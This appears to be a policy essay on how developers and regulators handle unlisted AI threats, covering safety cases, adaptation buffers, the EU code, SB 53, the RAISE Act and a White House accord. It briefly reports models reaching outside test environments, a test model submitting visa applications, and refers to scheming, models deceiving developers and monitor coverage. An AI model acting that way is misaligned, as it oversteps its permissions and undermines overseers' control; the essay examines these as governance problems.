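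Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues challenge the assumption about stealth by citing the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. In each accident, a single change passed ordinary checks and caused enormous damage, although nobody was hiding anything. A hostile model with the same access might therefore need much less skill than Google DeepMind had assumed. The reviewers found that the assumption was based on an intuitive comparison with human employees and wasn't supported by worked examples.

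It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Either way, the case was still vulnerable to unlisted threats, though the gap was now in its assumptions rather than in a list of threats. Because Google DeepMind had published the assumption, outsiders could find the gap in about four person-months.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can create a false sense of safety, because they can't rule out unknown risks and were developed for mature technologies. That is a good reason not to treat a finished case as permission to release a model everywhere at once. A developer that admits it may have missed a risk can still show how many people a resulting failure would reach and how quickly the developer could stop it.

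### Adaptation buffers

Some failures will get past the developer, and competitors may soon release models with abilities that a more careful company has held back. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that societies should reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread, by preparing hospitals, computer networks and public institutions as well as controlling models.

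Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It begins when the most advanced models make it clear that a dangerous ability is coming, and ends when the ability is widely available. The buffer is limited because, although the first model to reach a given level may be very expensive to train, matching it soon becomes much cheaper.

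For hacking, the buffer is now several months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Publishing a security fix can therefore give attackers useful information.

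Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable computers but has a six-month buffer, so it will be exposed for a year. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of an ability and by forecasting it earlier. If developers delayed open release by three months and researchers gave six more months of warning, the hospital would be exposed for only three months. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a similar head start.

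### Resilience or prevention?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting resilience first. Stronger defences help wherever an attack comes from. They think a strategy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is fragile, because one technical advance that makes models cheaper to train could defeat it. A government that wanted to restrict access for longer would need increasingly intrusive controls, such as licences for models and limits on what researchers may publish.

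Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find certain flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today.

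The precedent is weaker for current models because the older tools found flaws but left much of the work of an attack to human experts, whereas OpenAI's Astra found a way into a hardened browser and built the attack itself. Defenders can use such models too. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in the same article that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

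Some harms may leave no time to adapt. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. Toner also doubts that adaptation would work against a loss of human control over AI, or if several new threats arrived at once. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run. The practical disagreement is mostly about how long restrictions should last and how much governments should rely on them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sensibly argues that preparation must reinforce, not replace, efforts to control risks at their source.

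A more basic weakness of the adaptation buffer is that it starts only when people recognise what is coming. If nobody recognises a dangerous ability until somebody uses it, there is no buffer, and then only preparations that suit many different shocks will help. A hospital that has practised restoring its records and working on paper can cope better with a criminal attack, a faulty AI agent or a flood. Stocks of protective equipment and of drugs that work against many viruses would help in an epidemic nobody predicted. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is worthwhile, but it blocks only one route to harm.

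It is difficult to tell whether a country has prepared enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to measure resilience, but researchers choose what to measure partly by imagining the chain of events that leads to a shock. A country could therefore score well on the shocks they imagined and still do badly in one they had not considered. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

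Tse and colleagues include a society's resilience in the decision to release a model, so the same ability may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and too dangerous in another. This is logical, but people in every country can download open weights, so a developer that judges the risk by the best-prepared country will expose the others.

Governments also have weak incentives to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan note that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the executive. Mengesha adds that a few organisations pay for resilience, while its benefits are spread thinly across society.

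### The costs of caution

General safeguards delay benefits as well as harms. Suppose a medical model would prevent 100 deaths a month, and the developer holds it back for a two-month trial. Up to 200 people could die because of the delay. If there is a 1% chance that the trial catches a flaw that would have killed 10,000 people, it saves 100 lives on average and isn't worth the delay. If the chance is 5%, it saves 500 on average and is worth it. The decision therefore depends on the probability of a failure nobody has imagined, and nobody knows that probability. The developer can reduce the number of deaths during the delay by running the trial in the hospitals that would benefit most, provided those hospitals can watch the model closely.

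Restricted access also favours the organisations that get it first. Large technology companies can use a new model to find and repair flaws in their systems while a small hospital waits, and criminals may then attack the hospital because it is the easier target. Developers can correct some of this by reserving places for organisations that could not otherwise use the model and paying for the expert help they need.

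A safeguard can also be too general to work. If a monitor flags one in 1,000 of ten million daily conversations as unusual, staff will get 10,000 alarms a day. A team that can read 500 a day will leave 95% of them unread. A written promise to "escalate serious concerns" is also too general, because nobody knows which concerns are serious or who should act on them.

A more useful plan specifies the response without specifying the threat. For example, it could let the person on duty switch customers to the previous model for 24 hours if three unrelated customers report the same unexplained damage. Sometimes the reports will be a coincidence, and customers will lose a day's use of the new model. The developer should accept some false alarms and not punish the person who made the decision, or the next person on duty will wait for a fourth report before acting.

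## What regulators can require for unlisted threats

A developer is free to adopt or drop any of these safeguards, but regulators can make some of them compulsory. Regulators face the same choice as developers, between a list of threats and a general duty that covers threats nobody has named.

Four sets of rules apply, or will soon apply, to the largest developers. Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice to comply with its AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement with six companies ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

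| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Four risks that every signatory must assess | A minimum level of harm and three ways a model could cause it | The same as California | Controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models that get into systems they shouldn't |
| What is open | Any other large-scale risk the developer identifies | Very little | Extra reporting rules | Most of the detail |
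| Who decides | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The legislature | The legislature, though a new state office can add reporting rules | The companies |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in September, with first deadlines on 31 December |

### The EU's open duty

Of the four, only the EU code requires developers to look beyond a list. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each type, it lists what its model might do, using outside research, past incidents and near misses. It must also consider any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel, so officials can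 make every signatory consider a new threat without changing the law.

The developer then decides which of these risks are "systemic". A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The first condition could let a developer exclude a real threat. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, so a developer could argue that it isn't specific to the most advanced models. The AI Office could reply that a highly capable model that behaves badly does far more damage, but the text doesn't settle the question.

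In other ways the code is broader than the companies' own criteria. Fast or irreversible harm counts towards including a risk, but neither is required. Developers must draw on examples that include public mental health, so a signatory has to at least consider whether its chatbot reinforces users' delusions. Developers must set measurable levels for the four named risks, but they can use different criteria for any other risk that measurable levels don't suit, so a threat can qualify before anybody has built a test for it.

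The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours", but only when developers evaluate a risk they have already identified. If a tester studying cyberattacks comes across something unrelated, the developer should add it to the next list of possible risks. The code does not clearly require developers to run any tests that aren't aimed at an identified risk.

Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, the developer must add a safety margin. In setting it, the developer has to consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been, which is close to basing the margin on the record of earlier models. The code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size.

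In *AI Act Documents*, the code's drafters call it a voluntary tool. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show how they do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the AI Office receives the full framework and model reports, while the public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

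### Closed definitions in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

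A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. This makes voluntary promises more reliable, but it may discourage companies from making them. If a developer promised in its legally required framework to search for unknown threats, California might enforce that promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise putting it in another document.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control, death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Only the last kind can cover a near miss. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

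Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California will review the definitions that determine which models and companies its law applies to. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines whether the law covers a new threat.

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses almost the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers. The office can add reporting requirements, but it can't change the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, its annual report can recommend changes to any part of the law.

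An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by requiring companies to report incidents that merely gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final maximum is $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies need to know what they have to report, but the change removed most near misses from the reporting requirement, and these are the incidents most likely to reveal a new threat before it kills anyone.

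Federal law could also override both states' laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that separate state standards conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to replace them with a national law.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to recheck them, and have independent directors oversee the results. The monitoring should include cyber, biological and chemical risks, so in principle it could cover others too.

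Under another clause, companies should make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The clause followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached outside their test environments. It describes what the model does without specifying a purpose, so it would cover a model that broke into a system for a reason nobody had thought of.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set minimum internal standards for AI safety controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions monitoring alignment "around critical areas" and preventing unexpected access to systems, but it contains no commitment to search for other threats. The companies have not finished the standards, so they could still include one.

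Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies' voluntary pledges require them to hire auditors by 31 December but set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors will assess whether existing controls work, not what those controls leave out. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the measures and that such guardrails do not always work.

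The government has reacted to at least one incident that few threat lists would have included. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model still in testing submitted visa applications. The incident led the president's AI task force to take its first action, which was to tell developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Officials can respond quickly this way, but developers can't tell in advance what officials will care about.

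A separate federal scheme for reviewing frontier models is harder to judge. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking the president to release the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell how it treats unlisted threats.

### A blackout that fits no category

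Suppose electricity companies in Europe and the United States use the same AI model to plan maintenance. The model reads sensor data and ranks transformers for inspection, and engineers approve its plans. Nobody has noticed that it treats one pattern of slow overheating as a sensor fault. In May, two companies complain to the developer about missed warnings. The following January, during a cold week, hundreds of transformers fail. Some regions lose power for four days, 70 people die, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

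Only the EU code would have required the developer to think about anything like this before release. The code gives harm to critical infrastructure as an example of a possible risk, and lists unreliable performance as a source of risk. But the developer could decide that bad maintenance advice isn't specific to advanced AI, since older software also gives bad advice. If the AI Office accepted that reasoning, the code would require no further testing for bad maintenance advice.

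The complaints in May might count as near misses. Under the code, a developer that thinks the complaints seriously undermine its case for the model's safety must update its model report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. California and New York require nothing at this point, because nobody has died and the model has not deceived anyone.

After the blackout, the developer has to report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It might argue that a four-day power cut was reversible, but it would still have to report the deaths within ten days. Neither deadline starts until somebody connects the transformers with the model, which could take investigators months.

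Under California law, the blackout meets both harm thresholds but doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, because it involved no weapon, crime or escape from control. The law doesn't define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but the model was doing the job its users had given it. The developer would probably not have to report the blackout. The same is true under New York's definitions, unless the new office has added a broader reporting rule by then. A member of the public could file a report in either state, but officials wouldn't have to review it.

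The accord does not require anyone to report to the government. The task force did tell developers to report rogue behaviour, but a model does not count as rogue when it gives engineers bad advice and they approve it.

If California removed the three mechanisms and kept the levels of harm, the law would cover the blackout. It would still miss harm that happens to one person at a time. For example, it would not cover a chatbot that gravely harmed 5,600 users over a year, because no single incident would cause more than 50 casualties.

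### How insurance supervisors avoid naming the risk

Insurance supervisors have an older answer to this problem. They often regulate how well a company manages risk without specifying what might go wrong.

European and British insurers must carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment at least once a year and after any major change in their risks. A standard formula or an approved model sets each insurer's required capital. In the assessment, the insurer must explain which of its risks that calculation misses and how much capital it thinks it needs. Its board must take part, and the supervisor receives the results.

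A supervisor can require an insurer to hold extra capital, called a capital add-on, if it finds that the insurer's risks differ significantly from what the capital calculation assumes, or that its management is too weak to identify and control them. Suppose an insurer must hold £200 million and the supervisor discovers that one division's claims records are unreliable. It might add £20 million until the insurer fixes them. The supervisor doesn't need to know which loss the bad records obscure. Because the add-on ends when the records improve, the insurer also has a reason to fix them quickly.

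Supervisors can also demand information at short notice or order an independent expert's report at the company's expense. The PRA made several of these demands in its surprise exercise, DyGIST.

The evidence on how well these powers work is mixed. In 2017, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reviewed early assessments and found good progress, but wanted boards to be more involved and insurers to consider all their risks. When COVID-19 arrived, British insurers had been writing the assessments for four years, yet many had not noticed what their business-interruption policies might cover in a pandemic. They had enough capital to pay, so the wider system protected customers from an insurer's insolvency even though the assessments had missed the problem in the policy wording.

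Supervisors rarely impose add-ons, so there is little evidence about their effects. They may be rare because insurers fix problems to avoid them, or because supervisors are reluctant to confront insurers. There is a better example for demands for information, since the PRA asked insurers about silent cyber cover shortly before Lloyd's required clear wording. But the PRA had already named cyber as the risk, so this is weaker evidence for threats that nobody has named.

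A supervisor who checks only a company's own model can miss the same threats as the company. In June 2007, the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank announced a bigger dividend the next month. In September, after investors had stopped funding the bank, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The models measured losses on the bank's loans but did not cover the risk of losing its funding.

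An AI regulator could use all three powers. It could require a developer's own assessment to cover threats missing from its safety framework and estimate how much they add to total risk. If controls were weak, the regulator could restrict the developer's activities instead of requiring extra capital. For example, when Anthropic's monitor was sampling only 0.2% of the traffic on one of the company's systems, a regulator could have limited what agents could do there until the company checked more of the traffic. After the complaints in May, the regulator could have asked the developer for a list of electricity companies using the model and stopped the developer from adding more of them.

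Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model if it poses a serious systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give state officials comparable powers.

### Open duties and closed lists

An open duty to search for risks can cover new threats but is hard to enforce. After a blackout, for example, the AI Office would have to show that the developer's search had been inadequate given what was known at the time. The developer might produce a spreadsheet of 200 risks, including one row that reads "critical infrastructure: low". That row would do little to prevent a blackout, but the developer could cite it as evidence that it had considered the risk.

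American securities law requires companies to disclose whatever would matter to investors, and companies already treat this open-ended duty as box-ticking. Anthropic's long list of risk factors, for example, gives readers little idea of which dangers to take seriously. A regulator could check whether a developer's search for unlisted threats is also box-ticking by asking what changed because of it, such as which tests the developer added or which release it delayed. If nothing has changed in two years, the search is probably a formality.

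Closed lists are easier to enforce fairly, because a developer can tell in advance what it must do and a court can decide whether it did. This matters most when the penalty is severe, since people shouldn't pay millions for breaking a rule they couldn't have understood. But a closed list protects the public only from the threats legislators thought of when they wrote it.

Regulators could sensibly use broad wording for duties to look for threats, keep records and report, and reserve large fines for breaches of specific rules. Reporting too much under a vague duty does a developer little harm, but a vague ban could stop it from releasing a harmless product. Regulators would need enough staff to read the reports, including some useless ones, and a way to act on the few that mattered.

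### Reviews, records and temporary powers

A closed list goes out of date more slowly if the law sets a date for reviewing it. If officials review the list once a year and new threats appear evenly through the year, a threat waits six months on average for a review. The wait could be much longer if the legislature has to approve the change. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later. At that pace, a new threat would wait two years on average before any duty applied to it. By comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first using it internally. Legislators could shorten the wait by letting an agency add threats to the reporting rules while keeping decisions about penalties for themselves.

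Regulators could also require developers to keep the record of dropped threats that their own scans should produce. In an entry for the maintenance model, staff might write that they considered correlated errors in infrastructure, rejected the threat because engineers approve every plan, and would reconsider it after two similar complaints. The complaints in May would then have automatically reopened the question. The EU code comes close, since developers must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't explicitly require them to record what would change their minds.

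Legislators would also have to decide who can see the record of rejected threats. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and a similar exemption for these records would keep them from the press. Protecting them in court is harder to justify, because a victim may have no other way to learn that the developer knew about the danger. If legislators offered that protection, they could limit it to developers that followed up on the conditions they had set for reconsidering a threat.

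A regulator could have temporary emergency powers for threats that can't wait for a review. EU law lets the markets regulator, ESMA, temporarily ban financial products that seriously threaten investors, without listing the products in advance. ESMA must review each ban at least every three months. In July 2018 it banned selling binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices, to ordinary investors. It renewed the ban three times, then let it lapse after a year because most national regulators had introduced permanent ones.

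An AI regulator could have a similar power to restrict one use of a model for 90 days if several unrelated customers report serious harm that the developer can't explain. In May, the regulator might have stopped electricity companies from relying on the model's rankings while engineers inspected a sample of transformers. It would have to publish its reasons, and after 90 days it would have to renew the order or let it end. A false alarm could lose a developer 90 days of sales, so the law should allow a quick appeal.

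A deadline on a temporary order protects developers from a hasty decision that nobody gets round to reversing, but it can also end protection that people still need. The American terrorism insurance scheme expired at the end of 2014 because Congress had not agreed to renew it, and Congress restored it twelve days later. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to show that it has found the cause of the problem before an order lapses. A fixed limit on the number of renewals would prevent a temporary order from becoming a permanent ban without a vote.
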